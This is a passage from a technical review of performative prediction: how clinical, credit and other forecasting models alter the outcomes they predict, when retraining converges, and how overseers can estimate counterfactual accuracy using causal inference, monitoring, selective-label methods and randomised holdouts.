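The ward's forecast settles at 0.4, and 40% of patients then have the event. For planning beds, this is exactly what the manager wants. But the records would look the same on a ward where nobody reacted to the forecast and the rate had always been 0.4. Switching off the model would raise the number of events by half on the ward in the example and would change nothing on the other. An overseer who sees only the settled records cannot tell which ward this is. (A forecast that matched the rate both before and after deployment would be no more reassuring, since here it would mean that the model had changed nothing.)

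The earlier rounds contain the missing information. A forecast of 0.6 led to a rate of 0.3, and a forecast of 0.3 led to a rate of 0.45. If the rate changes linearly with the forecast, and nothing else on the ward changed between rounds, these two points are enough to calculate that the rate would be 0.6 without a forecast. An organisation that keeps only its latest model and data loses this evidence.

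The bank does worse with each retraining, even though each new forecast is the best fit to the data it has. The forecast ends at 0.5, where the expected error is 0.25, the highest any forecast could produce. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have an expected error of only 0.10.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the bank's problem by splitting performative risk into two parts: learning, which is how well a new model fits the current data, and steering, which is the change in the model's loss when its deployment changes the data. If the bank replaces its forecast of 0.5 with 0, the expected error on its current records doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. After deployment, the default rate drops to 0.1 and the error falls by 0.4, to 0.1. The bank can calculate the increase from its current records, but not the fall. Forecasting 1 would lead nine in ten borrowers to default and give the same error as forecasting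 0, so rewarding forecasters for low error can reward them for steering people towards either outcome.

### When retraining settles, and where

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The constant ε measures how sensitive the world is to the model. If the model's parameters change, the data it produces may change by at most ε times as much. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to move the cases in one to turn it into the other. The constant β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change when a case or the model changes, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, a small change in the data can move the best-fitting model a long way, so low curvature makes retraining less stable.

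For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1. It is 0.5 on the ward and 0.8 at the bank. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by ε × β/γ, which here equals ε. The ward's forecast comes within 0.01 of its stable value after 5 retrainings and the bank's after 17. If any of the conditions fails, the forecast may never settle. With the threshold treatment described earlier, for example, it would alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

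A smooth response can cause the same trouble if it is strong enough. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed medical scores that prompt action to lower a patient's risk. They showed that repeated retraining will make the score swing between two values, unless it starts at the stable score, if the risk near that score falls by at least as much as the score rises. Suppose the event rate on the ward were 0.8 − p, where p is the forecast. A forecast of 0.8 would prompt enough treatment to prevent every event. The retrained model would then forecast 0, treatment would stop, and the rate would return to 0.8. Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination, where a successful campaign makes the disease look so rare that a model fitted to the new data might seem to justify ending the campaign.

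Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good result. Perdomo and colleagues showed that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. When ε is small, the two must be close. For the bank, however, the bound is 0.8, which rules out no forecast because every possible forecast is within 0.5 of the stable one.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the stable model can be the worst one available, by an arbitrarily large margin. They also showed that, for a broad class of problems that includes the bank's, the curvature of performative risk is at least γ − 2εβ. When ε is below γ/(2β), the graph of error against forecast curves upward, and ordinary search methods can find its lowest point. Above that threshold, the graph can curve downward. For squared error, the threshold is 0.5, while retraining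 converges for any ε below 1. The bank's ε of 0.8 lies between the two. Its curvature is 2 − 2 × 0.8 × 2 = −1.2, and retraining moves the bank steadily to the forecast with the highest error.

As a remedy, Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the distribution map and then choosing the model with the lowest performative risk according to that estimate. This would solve the bank's problem if the bank knew that the default rate was 0.1 + 0.8p. To find out, it would have to try different forecasts and observe the resulting default rates, and any mistake about how the default rate responds to the forecast would carry over to the choice of model.

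### A forecast that passes the checks and explains nothing

The general theory allows a model to change anything about the data, including the features it uses as inputs. For instance, applicants may close a credit card to improve their score. Kim and Perdomo studied a narrower case, outcome performativity, in which a prediction can change a person's outcome but not the recorded features. Kehrenberg and colleagues illustrate this with American schools that predict which pupils are likely to drop out. Extra help can change whether a pupil graduates but not the past grades used to make the prediction.

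In this setting, each person's outcome depends only on that person's features and prediction. A school with a fixed number of tutors breaks this condition, because a high risk score for one pupil may take help away from another. For the same reason, the intensive-care unit that offers ECMO to some patients may not fit the theory if machines are scarce.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, used the narrower setting to answer the question that the 1954 papers had left open, of how to find a forecast that comes true. The answer doesn't require reactions to be free of jumps. It also demands much more than a correct average. For each test c in a chosen collection, the average of

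c(x, p) × (y − p)

must be close to zero, where x is a person's features, p the prediction and y the outcome. If the only test is the constant 1, predictions and outcomes need only have the same average. Adding a test that equals 1 for women and 0 for men requires the averages to match for women too, and further tests can cover combinations of age, diagnosis and predicted risk. When the collection is rich enough, no test in it can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the predicted probabilities.

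One suitable algorithm makes predictions one at a time. For each new person, it adds up its errors on earlier cases, giving more weight to similar people with similar predictions, and searches for a prediction that makes the total zero. If even 1 would have been too low in the past, it predicts 1, and if even 0 would have been too high, it predicts 0. After n cases, the developer has n slightly different prediction rules and deploys them as one model that picks a rule at random for each person. The remaining mismatch shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many cases make it ten times smaller.

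Random choice overcomes the jumps. On the ward with the perfect treatment, the model could assign half the patients a risk of exactly 50% and the others a risk of 49.9%. Staff treat only the first half and the rest fall ill, so the overall illness rate is about 50%, as predicted. The tests don't detect the problem because they must vary smoothly with the prediction, so they treat 49.9% and 50% almost alike. An auditor who compared the two groups would find that every patient in the 49.9% group fell ill and none in the 50% group did. Auditors of real systems should therefore look closely at cases on either side of any threshold where staff begin to act.

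Perdomo also shows that a model can pass tests of whether its predictions match outcomes and still predict poorly. In the paper's example, the event rate is 0.01 above the prediction for predictions up to 0.5 and 0.01 below it for higher ones. A model that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every smooth test to within any chosen margin. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, no better than treating every outcome as a coin toss. Predicting 0 for everyone, or 1 for everyone, would reduce the error to 0.01. The random model is also stable, so refitting it to the data it produces would give no reason to abandon it.

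Kim and Perdomo's own method aims for the optimal model instead. It learns how outcomes respond to each possible decision, so it needs data on decisions other than those the current model recommends.

### Medical models retrained on outcomes they have altered

The main practical danger for hospitals is that developers mistake a model's effect for a change in the disease. Liley and colleagues give the example of a score that predicts emergency admissions and treats a certain drug as a risk factor. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of those patients are admitted. If developers then refit the score using the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes, the drug will look safer than it is. The new score is accurate for patients whose doctors saw the old one, but once it replaces the old score, doctors no longer get the warning that led them to stop the drug.

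They also prove by counterexample that better fitting methods can produce worse observed performance after an update, so a hospital might reject an improved model. For this reason, they call a 2019 US Food and Drug Administration proposal, which would allow updates as long as the developer monitored performance, "potentially seriously flawed". They accept simple retraining when people only want accurate forecasts and the conditions for convergence hold. Their results are mathematical and include no patient data.

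One alternative is to keep the old score and use the new one alongside it. Doctors would act on the old score first, then on the new score, which estimates the remaining risk. They would then be using the new score in the same situation that produced the data it was built from. In a simplified setting, Liley and colleagues show that repeating this can bring all patients to about the same level of risk, but the cost of the interventions may have no limit.

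Two groups have tested retraining on real hospital records with simulated reactions to the model's predictions. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used 31,269 intensive care records from Boston, where about 10% of the patients died. The researchers assumed that if the model wrongly predicted a patient would die, clinicians would withdraw treatment and the patient would die. To simulate this self-fulfilling prediction, the researchers changed that patient's outcome from survival to death in the records used for later training.

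The researchers trained a model on a tenth of the records, updated it repeatedly on altered records and tested it on unaltered ones. They set the threshold for predicting death so that the model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, and reset it after every update to keep this false positive rate at 20% on the training and update records, including the altered ones. On the unaltered test records, the rate kept rising over about 50 updates, while the AUC remained stable. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but it flagged more and more of them. A real hospital could not detect this because it would have no unaltered records to test on; the wrongly flagged patients would have died.

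This version of the experiment assumes that clinicians always follow the model and that every wrongly flagged patient dies. When the simulated clinicians were more sceptical, the false positive rate rose much less. Training on all the data collected so far also limited the damage, while refitting to the past year alone was among the worst ways to update the model. Earlier research on the same hospital had recommended using only the past year, because such a model adapted fastest to a new records system. A hospital therefore needs to know why its data changed before it decides how much of the old data to keep.

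Adam and colleagues also compared models over the years covered by the records. A model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did much worse than one updated every year on unaltered outcomes, but better than one updated on altered outcomes. They seem to have scored the first updated model against unaltered outcomes and the second against altered ones, so the size of the difference between the two is hard to interpret.

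Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated self-defeating predictions using records from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided the Boston intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death in one period and simulated its use in the next. They assumed that staff saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, and changed those patients' outcomes to survival. After one retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model raised more false alarms. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as would be expected if they had learned from patients whom the earlier model had helped to save.

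These are large effects for so few prevented deaths, and prevention may not explain all of them. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected some patients whom the model had called safe, so that 1% of correct predictions of survival ended in death. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients would die without intervention, as in Adam and colleagues' data. The model correctly predicts 90 of these deaths, and staff prevent four or five. The model also correctly predicts survival for about 400 of the other 900 patients, but four of those 400 then die of neglect. Neglect would then change about as many outcomes as successful treatment, and the deaths it adds are among patients with low scores, which is especially damaging to the AUC. The retrained models also appear to have been tested on altered outcomes, so part of the decline may be the kind of measurement error that Ansari and colleagues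 demonstrated without any retraining.

In another experiment, Vaid and colleagues found that one model can spoil the data for a different one. They simulated a model that warned of acute kidney injury, then used the resulting records to train a model that predicted death. Kidney injury had preceded 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data. When the warnings prevented 5% of the injuries that the model had correctly predicted, the records contained 18 fewer deaths; when they prevented 50%, the records contained 185 fewer. The AUC of the mortality model dropped only from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst. But the area under its precision–recall curve, which depends more on how many alarms are correct, fell from 0.23 to 0.16. The developers of the mortality model might not know that the kidney injury model existed.

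Vaid and colleagues tried two repairs: recording whether staff had acted on a prediction, and dropping the patients for whom they had. After retraining, these repairs mostly restored the area under the precision–recall curve but not the specificity. In the kidney experiment, neither helped noticeably when staff acted on many predictions.

### What stability certifies

An overseer can easily check stability by collecting outcomes while the model is in use, fitting the best alternative to them and comparing its loss with the deployed model's. If the alternative is no better, the deployed model is stable, at least among the types of model the overseer tried. Retraining on new data would then not improve the forecast, and a bed manager or an insurer can rely on it as long as people keep reacting in the same way.

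The check requires outcomes for everyone or for a representative sample. A bank that sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts can keep confirming a model that is wrong about the applicants it refuses, as in the toy population of Valdrighi and colleagues.

Even with complete data, an overseer can't learn from a model's stability what the outcome would be without the model, or how any other model would perform in use. Kehrenberg and colleagues regard optimality as hard to certify because it depends on how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce, whereas one can establish stability by examining a single model. An overseer can reject the bank's forecast of 0.5 only by learning what happens at other forecasts, which requires either varying the forecast on purpose or assuming something about how the outcome responds to it.

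There is also disagreement about what a forecaster should aim for. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two views identified by Khosrowi. On the mitigation view, forecasters should model people's reactions and correct for them, so the ward should publish 0.4. On the appraisal view, the effects of a forecast can be a reason to choose it, so the ward might publish 1, which would reduce the event rate to 0.1, the lowest it can reach. Khosrowi rejects both views as they stand, because mitigation can give up real benefits and appraisal can undermine the model's credibility. The second objection seems particularly strong for a warning system, because staff who learned that the ward had inflated its forecasts would probably stop responding to them.

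Nearly all the evidence for this theory comes from proofs and simulations. Kehrenberg and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no study that had collected a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording what followed. Such a study might be expensive or unethical, and it would cover only the models deployed, so it would be of little use to anyone who later wanted a different type of model. Researchers instead simulate the whole process or add simulated reactions to real records. For example, Perdomo and colleagues took real credit records and assumed that applicants adjusted features such as their number of credit lines according to a formula, and that these changes did not affect whether they defaulted.

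The basic theory also assumes that people finish reacting to one model before the next one arrives, and that the same model always produces the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, but that loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new credit model. Liability insurers pay claims so slowly that, if they updated their reserving model every year, they would introduce the sixth version before paying half the cost of the claims reserved under the first.

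## Estimating what would have happened without the model

On the ward of 1,000 patients, half of those with an alert would have gone into septic shock without it, but only a quarter did. To check whether the model still picks out the right patients, an overseer needs to know the half, which nobody recorded. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, has several methods for estimating that figure from ordinary records, but they all need assumptions that the records cannot fully confirm.

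The overseer must first decide whether to estimate outcomes without the model or outcomes without the treatment. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that this choice affects which data are suitable and which assumptions they require. Removing the model would return patients to the care they received before it was introduced, which may already have included the treatment. The two options are therefore equivalent only if nobody received the treatment then.

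### Adding back the prevented events

Ansari and colleagues assume that a model changes care only through its alerts. Patients without an alert then fare as they would have without the model, so every event the model prevented would have happened to a patient with an alert. If the overseer knows how many events the model prevented, it can add them back to that group's count.

Let P(D) be the share of patients who have the event now and P(A) the share with an alert. Let CE be the model's causal effect on the event rate, which is the rate with the model minus the rate without it. The event rate without the model is then P(D) − CE, and the corrected measures are

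positive predictive value = P(D among alerts) − CE / P(A)

sensitivity = 1 − P(D and no alert) / (P(D) − CE)

specificity = P(no D and no alert) / (1 − P(D) + CE).

Negative predictive value needs no correction, as noted earlier.

Everything here except CE is in the records. The easiest way to find CE is to compare today's event rate with the rate before deployment, but this works only if nothing else has changed, which Ansari and colleagues think is rare in a hospital. They instead calculate CE from the effect of the treatment and the change in who receives it. The model makes no difference to patients whom clinicians would treat either way, or would leave untreated either way. It matters to patients who receive the treatment only because of the model, and to any who miss out because of it. Nobody can tell from the records who belongs to which group. But the patients whom clinicians would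 treat either way count equally before and after deployment, so they cancel out:

CE = (average effect on those treated after deployment × share treated after) − (average effect on those treated before × share treated before).

Suppose the hospital introduced the treatment together with the model, so the share of patients treated rose from 0 to 20%. If the treatment lowers recipients' risk by an average of 25 percentage points, CE is −5 points. Positive predictive value is then 0.25 + 0.05/0.20 = 50%, and sensitivity is 1 − 0.04/0.14 = 71%, which are the true values. The table shows what happens if the overseer is wrong about the treatment.

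| Assumed fall in risk per treated patient | Effect on event rate (CE) | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25% | 56% | 84% |
| 10 points | −2 points | 35% | 64% | 85% |
| 25 points (true) | −5 points | 50% | 71% | 88% |
| 40 points | −8 points | 65% | 76% | 92% |

All four rows come from the same hospital records. An overseer who overestimates the benefit of the treatment will also overestimate the benefit of the model.

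Ansari and colleagues tested the formulas on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians, varying how much weight the clinicians gave to alerts. The uncorrected figures showed the large errors described earlier, but the corrected ones stayed close to the true values. This held whether the treatment was new or already in use, whether or not treating some patients took the treatment away from others, and even when a new laboratory test was also prompting treatment. The corrected estimates varied most at high alert thresholds, because P(A) is very small there and dividing by it magnifies small errors.

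This confirms that the algebra works when its main assumption holds, which the simulation guaranteed. The simulated clinicians could see some risk factors that were unavailable to the model, but Ansari and colleagues gave those factors no weight in treatment decisions. Real clinicians often treat a patient because of something they notice at the bedside.

### Where the treatment effect comes from

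Clinicians tend to treat sicker patients, so treated patients can do worse than untreated ones even when the treatment works. To estimate the treatment's effect from records, an analyst has to compare patients who are alike in everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If the records lack one of these factors, a problem statisticians call unmeasured confounding, the estimate may be wrong, and no test on the same records will reveal the error.

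Ansari and colleagues warn that adding the treatment to the model as another input can make the problem worse. An ordinary prediction model often learns to associate treatment with high risk, so it raises its risk estimates for the patients whom the treatment has made safer.

They also work out how much damage confounding does. If the estimated treatment effect is wrong by b, both before and after deployment, the size of the error in positive predictive value is

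b × (rise in share treated) / (share with an alert).

On the ward, the rise in treatment equals the share of alerts, so a 15-point error in the treatment effect becomes a 15-point error in positive predictive value. If only one alert in five had led to extra treatment, the error would be 3 points. In an intensive-care unit that is always full, alerts cannot increase admissions, so Ansari and colleagues conclude that the error would be close to zero.

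That last conclusion seems too optimistic because it requires b to stay the same after deployment. In a full unit, the model affects outcomes only by changing which patients get the beds. Clinicians who used to choose by bedside impressions would now choose partly by alerts, so the confounding would probably change.

Estimating a treatment's effect from records also requires that clinicians sometimes treat similar patients differently, a condition known as overlap or positivity. On the ward, everyone with an alert receives the treatment and nobody else does, so there are no comparable untreated patients. The 25-point figure would have to come from a trial or from a hospital where clinicians treat such patients differently. The treatment's effect doesn't depend on the model, so someone may already have measured it. But the patients in a trial may respond differently from those the model flags.

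The assumption that the model acts only through alerts can fail as well. Suppose that, without the model, only 30 of the 800 patients with no alert would have gone into shock, and that another 10 did so because staff took the lack of an alert as reassurance. The true positive predictive value is still 50%, and the true sensitivity is 100 out of 130, or 77%. The model has prevented 50 events and caused 10, so CE is −4 points, and the formulas give 45% and 69%. Both estimates are too low because the formulas attribute the whole change to patients with alerts. Two of the simulated settings appear to include this kind of effect, since clinicians there treated less often when no alert appeared, and the estimates remained accurate. The formulas may therefore tolerate some failure of the assumption, though how much is unclear. They also cover only a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, whereas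 many hospital models update a score every few minutes or hours.

### Accuracy under a stated treatment policy

Another approach is to choose a treatment policy and estimate how accurate the predictions would be if everyone followed it. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, wants to know the patient's risk of heart disease without one. Many people in the records took statins, so their outcomes don't reflect their risk without the drug. Excluding them doesn't solve the problem, because the people who remain are healthier than average.

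The usual remedy is to give more weight to the untreated patients who most resemble treated ones. Suppose a hospital leaves 25 of its 100 severe cases and 75 of its 100 mild cases untreated. Among the untreated, 15 severe cases and 15 mild cases have the event, a raw rate of 30%. After weighting, each untreated severe case counts as four patients and each untreated mild case as one and a third, so the rate is (60 + 20) out of 200, or 40%. A model that forecast an average risk of 40% without treatment would be right, although its forecast would seem too high compared with the raw rate.

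Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, apply the same weights to a model's errors, counting each untreated patient's squared error in inverse proportion to that patient's chance of going untreated. The resulting error estimate is valid even if the prediction model is badly built, which is essential for an auditor. In one simulation, they compared an ordinary model with one designed to predict outcomes without treatment. On the recorded outcomes, the ordinary model looked better, with an average squared error of 2.9 against 5.5. If nobody had received the treatment, its error would have been 3.6 and the other model's 1.0. The weighted estimates matched these true values.

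The weights depend on a second model, which estimates each patient's chance of treatment, and that model can be wrong. In another simulation, the uncorrected estimate of squared error was 2.1% too low. Weighting with a poor model of treatment made the estimate worse, at 4.7% too high. Boyer and colleagues therefore recommend a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines the weights with a model of the expected error and is right if either model is correct.

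They then tried the methods on a study of 4,149 Americans with no history of heart disease or statin use. On recorded outcomes, the ordinary model had a squared error of 0.069, and the model designed for patients without statins had 0.072. All three correction methods reversed this order, but their estimates of the errors differed. For the ordinary model, they were 0.086, 0.090 and 0.109. The three estimates should match, apart from chance, if the supporting models are right, so at least one of those models is probably wrong. The gap between the two prediction models' errors was also small compared with the uncertainty. An overseer could say with some confidence that both models would have larger errors without statins than they had on recorded outcomes, but not how much larger.

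Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extend the weighting to treatments that may start at any time. They follow each patient only while the patient's care matches the policy, and give extra weight to similar patients whose care still matches it. They applied this to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant, using 30% of the data to test the predictions. The event was death or removal from the list because of worsening health. The average predicted risk over three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, both close to the weighted outcomes. The chance that the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the event sooner was 0.749 without a transplant but only 0.561 with one, little better than chance. Someone allocating livers could therefore put some trust in the model's ranking of who most needs a transplant,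 but much less in its ranking of who would do best after one. A single accuracy figure for the mixture of patients in the records would have hidden this difference.

Keogh and van Geloven also ran simulations that deliberately violated their assumptions. The weighted estimates became biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were still closer to the truth than estimates from only the patients who happened to follow the policy. This is a good reason to prefer weighting to the simpler method, but it doesn't make the weighted estimates reliable. Balcarcel and colleagues add that predictions of this kind need rich data, ideally from randomised trials, and that many hospitals don't have such data.

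### Watching untreated patients for a change

An overseer may only need to know whether a model has got worse since deployment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can be easier than estimating exactly how good the model is. They monitor only patients who received standard care, whose outcomes the extra treatment could not have altered, and check whether those with a given forecast still have the event as often as they used to. They don't compare overall measures such as the AUC, because these would shift whenever clinicians changed whom they treated.

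The method first uses early patients to establish the normal relation between forecasts and outcomes. For each later untreated patient, it records the gap between the outcome and the expected risk. For each possible date of change, it adds up the gaps since that date, then keeps the largest total. This technique is called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The method raises an alarm when the largest total exceeds a limit, which is set by simulating how large that total would grow by chance if nothing had changed.

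Feng and colleagues prove that this works if treated and untreated patients with the same forecast would have had the same risk under standard care, or if their risks would have differed but the resulting bias stays constant. For instance, clinicians may spot and treat the sickest patients among those with a 50% forecast, leaving the untreated patients with a risk of only 40%. If the risk among the untreated later rises to 55%, the overseer can infer that the whole group's risk has also risen by 15 points, to 65%. This improves on methods that require knowing each patient's chance of treatment, because that chance keeps changing as clinicians get used to a model.

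The method has fewer untreated patients to use when clinicians trust the model more. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who ignored the forecasts, clinicians who treated in proportion to them, and clinicians who treated nearly everyone with a forecast above 50% and hardly anyone with a lower one. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, greater trust delayed the alarm substantially, because few of those patients remained untreated. When it deteriorated equally for low-risk and high-risk patients, trust made little difference. On the ward in the example, where staff treat everyone with an alert, the method could not show whether the alerts were still right.

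The constant-bias condition can also fail when a model deteriorates. Clinicians who suspect the deterioration may rely more on their own judgement, and the patients they leave untreated will then differ from those they left untreated before. In a simulation where this change coincided with the deterioration, the method's chance of detecting the deterioration dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider such exact timing unlikely.

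They tried the method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had started in May. By then, the department had altered its use of anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus may have affected their health. The alarm could not show which of these was responsible. Ansari and colleagues also object that such tests don't measure how far performance has fallen. The trial was easy, too, because the researchers applied the model to old records and no clinician had acted on its forecasts.

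### Outcomes that a decision blocked

When a judge detains a defendant or a bank refuses a loan, there is no recorded outcome to correct. The general difficulty, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve. Weighting can make up for the missing outcomes if the records contain everything that influenced the decision, but judges also respond to unrecorded things, such as a defendant's manner in court.

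Differences between judges offer a way around this. If a court assigns cases at random, a defendant whom one judge detained might have gone free under another. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses these differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released fail, meaning they commit a crime or miss the trial. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100, and 18 of those fail. To test a risk model, the analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the 20 with the highest predicted risk. If 9 of those 20 had failed, 9 failures remain among the other 70. The model would then have done better than the strict judge, who had 12 failures at the same release rate.

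The comparison uses only observed outcomes, so it cannot cover the defendants whom even the most lenient judge detained. Nobody knows what those 10 defendants would have done if released, and the model might have released some of them. The failure rate for all 100 defendants could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the 10 would have failed, to 28%, if all of them would have.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, examine when an exact answer is possible. They treat the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, which affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. With two judges, the calculation divides the extra failures by the extra releases, here 6 by 20, to get 30%. This is the failure rate for everyone only if the defendants whose release depends on the judge are as risky, on average, as the rest. Judges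 try to release the safest defendants first, so the extra 20 are likely to be riskier than most. The assumption must be false here, because 30% exceeds the highest possible rate, 28%. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer "overly strong" and derive the narrowest possible range for cases where those assumptions fail.

The lenient-judge method also has practical weaknesses. It assumes that judges affect the outcome only through their decisions, which may not be true if lenient judges also impose closer supervision. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide for researchers, adds that each judge's leniency has to be estimated. When many judges each hear few cases, some will look lenient by chance, and the standard calculation becomes biased. The guide recommends a version of the calculation designed to remove this bias.

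When every decision-maker refuses the same cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) takes their agreement as evidence and fills in the missing outcomes with the ones the experts evidently expected. This is reasonable if the experts are right. In the earlier ECMO example, this method would record the self-fulfilling prediction as the outcome, even for patients who never had a chance to disprove it.

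*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies a similar problem after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. The researchers score a model in the ordinary way where the outcome is certain, and compare it with experts' guesses about what would have happened where the outcome is uncertain. Keeping the two scores separate is sensible, but experts who share the beliefs that led to withdrawal will probably repeat any mistakes in those beliefs. Their agreement with the model is therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

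### When the features fix the prediction

The methods so far estimate the effect of a treatment or a decision. An overseer might prefer to estimate the effect of the prediction directly, especially if people react to it in many ways. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, explain that this is hard because most models always give the same prediction for the same features. The overseer needs to compare people with identical features and different predictions, but the records of such a model contain no such people.

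Suppose a bank forecasts default from a single feature x, the applicant's level of debt, and its forecast is always 0.4x. Defaults turn out to average 0.6x. The forecast may have no effect, with debt alone producing the 0.6x, or debt may contribute 0.4x directly while the forecast raises the interest rate, which adds half the forecast's value, another 0.2x. Both explanations fit the old records equally well, however many records there are. If the bank adopts a new model that forecasts 0.8x, the first explanation implies that defaults will stay at 0.6x and the second that they will rise to 0.8x.

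Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general unless something breaks the link between features and predictions, or the overseer can assume more about how each affects the outcome. They describe three ways out:

- **Randomness.** If the model adds some random noise to its predictions, similar people receive different ones. In their simulations, even a little noise was enough.
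- **Complexity.** If the forecast bends with debt while debt's own effect is a straight line, any bend in the default rate must come from the forecast. The overseer has to know that the direct effect really is simpler than the model.
- **Thresholds.** If the model only issues or withholds an alert, patients just above and just below the threshold are almost alike, so a jump in outcomes there shows the alert's effect. Without further assumptions, this says nothing about patients far from the threshold.

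They checked these results on US census data with simulated reactions to the predictions. The task was to forecast outcomes under a new model using records made under an old one. When one of the three conditions held, including the old predictions as an input made the forecasts accurate. When none held, including them made the forecasts worse, so an overseer can't assume that adding the predictions to the analysis will help.

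All three routes require the organisation to have stored its predictions alongside the features and outcomes, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say is rare in the datasets researchers use. The theory also fails when one person's prediction affects someone else, as in the earlier example of the school tutors. The more a new model's predictions differ from the old ones, the more the estimate depends on assumptions instead of data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore advise changing a model in small steps and checking the outcomes after each.

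## Withholding or randomising some predictions

Estimates from ordinary records depend on assumptions about outcomes that nobody observed. An organisation that runs its own model can observe some of those outcomes. It makes predictions for everyone, hides a randomly chosen share from the people who would act on them, and compares the results.

Suppose the ward with 1,000 patients tosses a coin to decide whether to show staff each of its 200 alerts, and this hides 100 of them. Staff treat the 100 patients whose alerts they see, and 25 go into shock. They care for the other 100 as they did before they had the model, and 50 go into shock. The positive predictive value is therefore 50% when staff don't see the alerts, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how well the treatment works or how clinicians decide to use it. The difference in the rate of shock between the two groups, 25 percentage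 points, is the effect of showing an alert.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients that included a holdout group. Software used an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate every patient's risk of death, but doctors received no warnings about patients in the holdout group. In that group, patients rated as high-risk were far more likely to die than the rest, even after adjustment for age and sex. No warning had influenced those deaths, so they are good evidence that the estimates were accurate. High-risk patients died at a rate about 31% lower when doctors received warnings, so the estimates would have looked less accurate in the group with warnings.

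Hiding alerts one at a time can mislead staff. On a ward where alerts usually appear, a patient with a hidden alert looks like one with a low predicted risk, and staff may watch that patient less closely than they did before they had a model. More than 50 of the 100 might then go into shock, which would exaggerate both the model's accuracy and its benefit. A hospital can tell staff which patients the model does not cover, but staff may then watch those patients more closely than usual.

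A bank would learn little by hiding its credit score if loan officers refused the same applicants anyway. It would have to lend to a random sample of the people it normally refuses and bear the losses. An insurer could more easily hide the reserve its model predicts from negotiators on randomly chosen claims and see whether those claims settle for different amounts from the rest, although liability claims might take years to settle.

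Organisations can also randomise the treatment itself. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians normally followed the model closely when booking follow-up appointments. In another version, the hospital assigned appointments at random, with better odds for patients whom the model recommended for one. Because the hospital set these odds, it could weight the outcomes without estimating anybody's chance of treatment. Randomising revealed a failing model sooner when the risk had changed for patients with appointments, but later when it had changed for patients without them, because randomising left fewer patients without an appointment.

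### Testing whether predictions affect outcomes

An organisation may first want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random. For each case, the organisation tosses a fair coin to decide whether to issue a "yes" or a "no". People act on the prediction as usual. The organisation then compares how often the event follows each prediction, using a chi-squared test to check whether any difference is larger than chance would normally produce. It can run this experiment while collecting data, before it trains or deploys a model.

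The comparison would not work with ordinary predictions, because any useful model separates cases that were already different, and their outcomes will differ too. Rain follows forecasts of rain more often than forecasts of dry weather, although the forecasts have no effect on the weather. When a coin toss decides the prediction, the prediction contains no information about the case, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce has to come from the predictions.

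If the event follows a "no" at rate a and a "yes" at rate b, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

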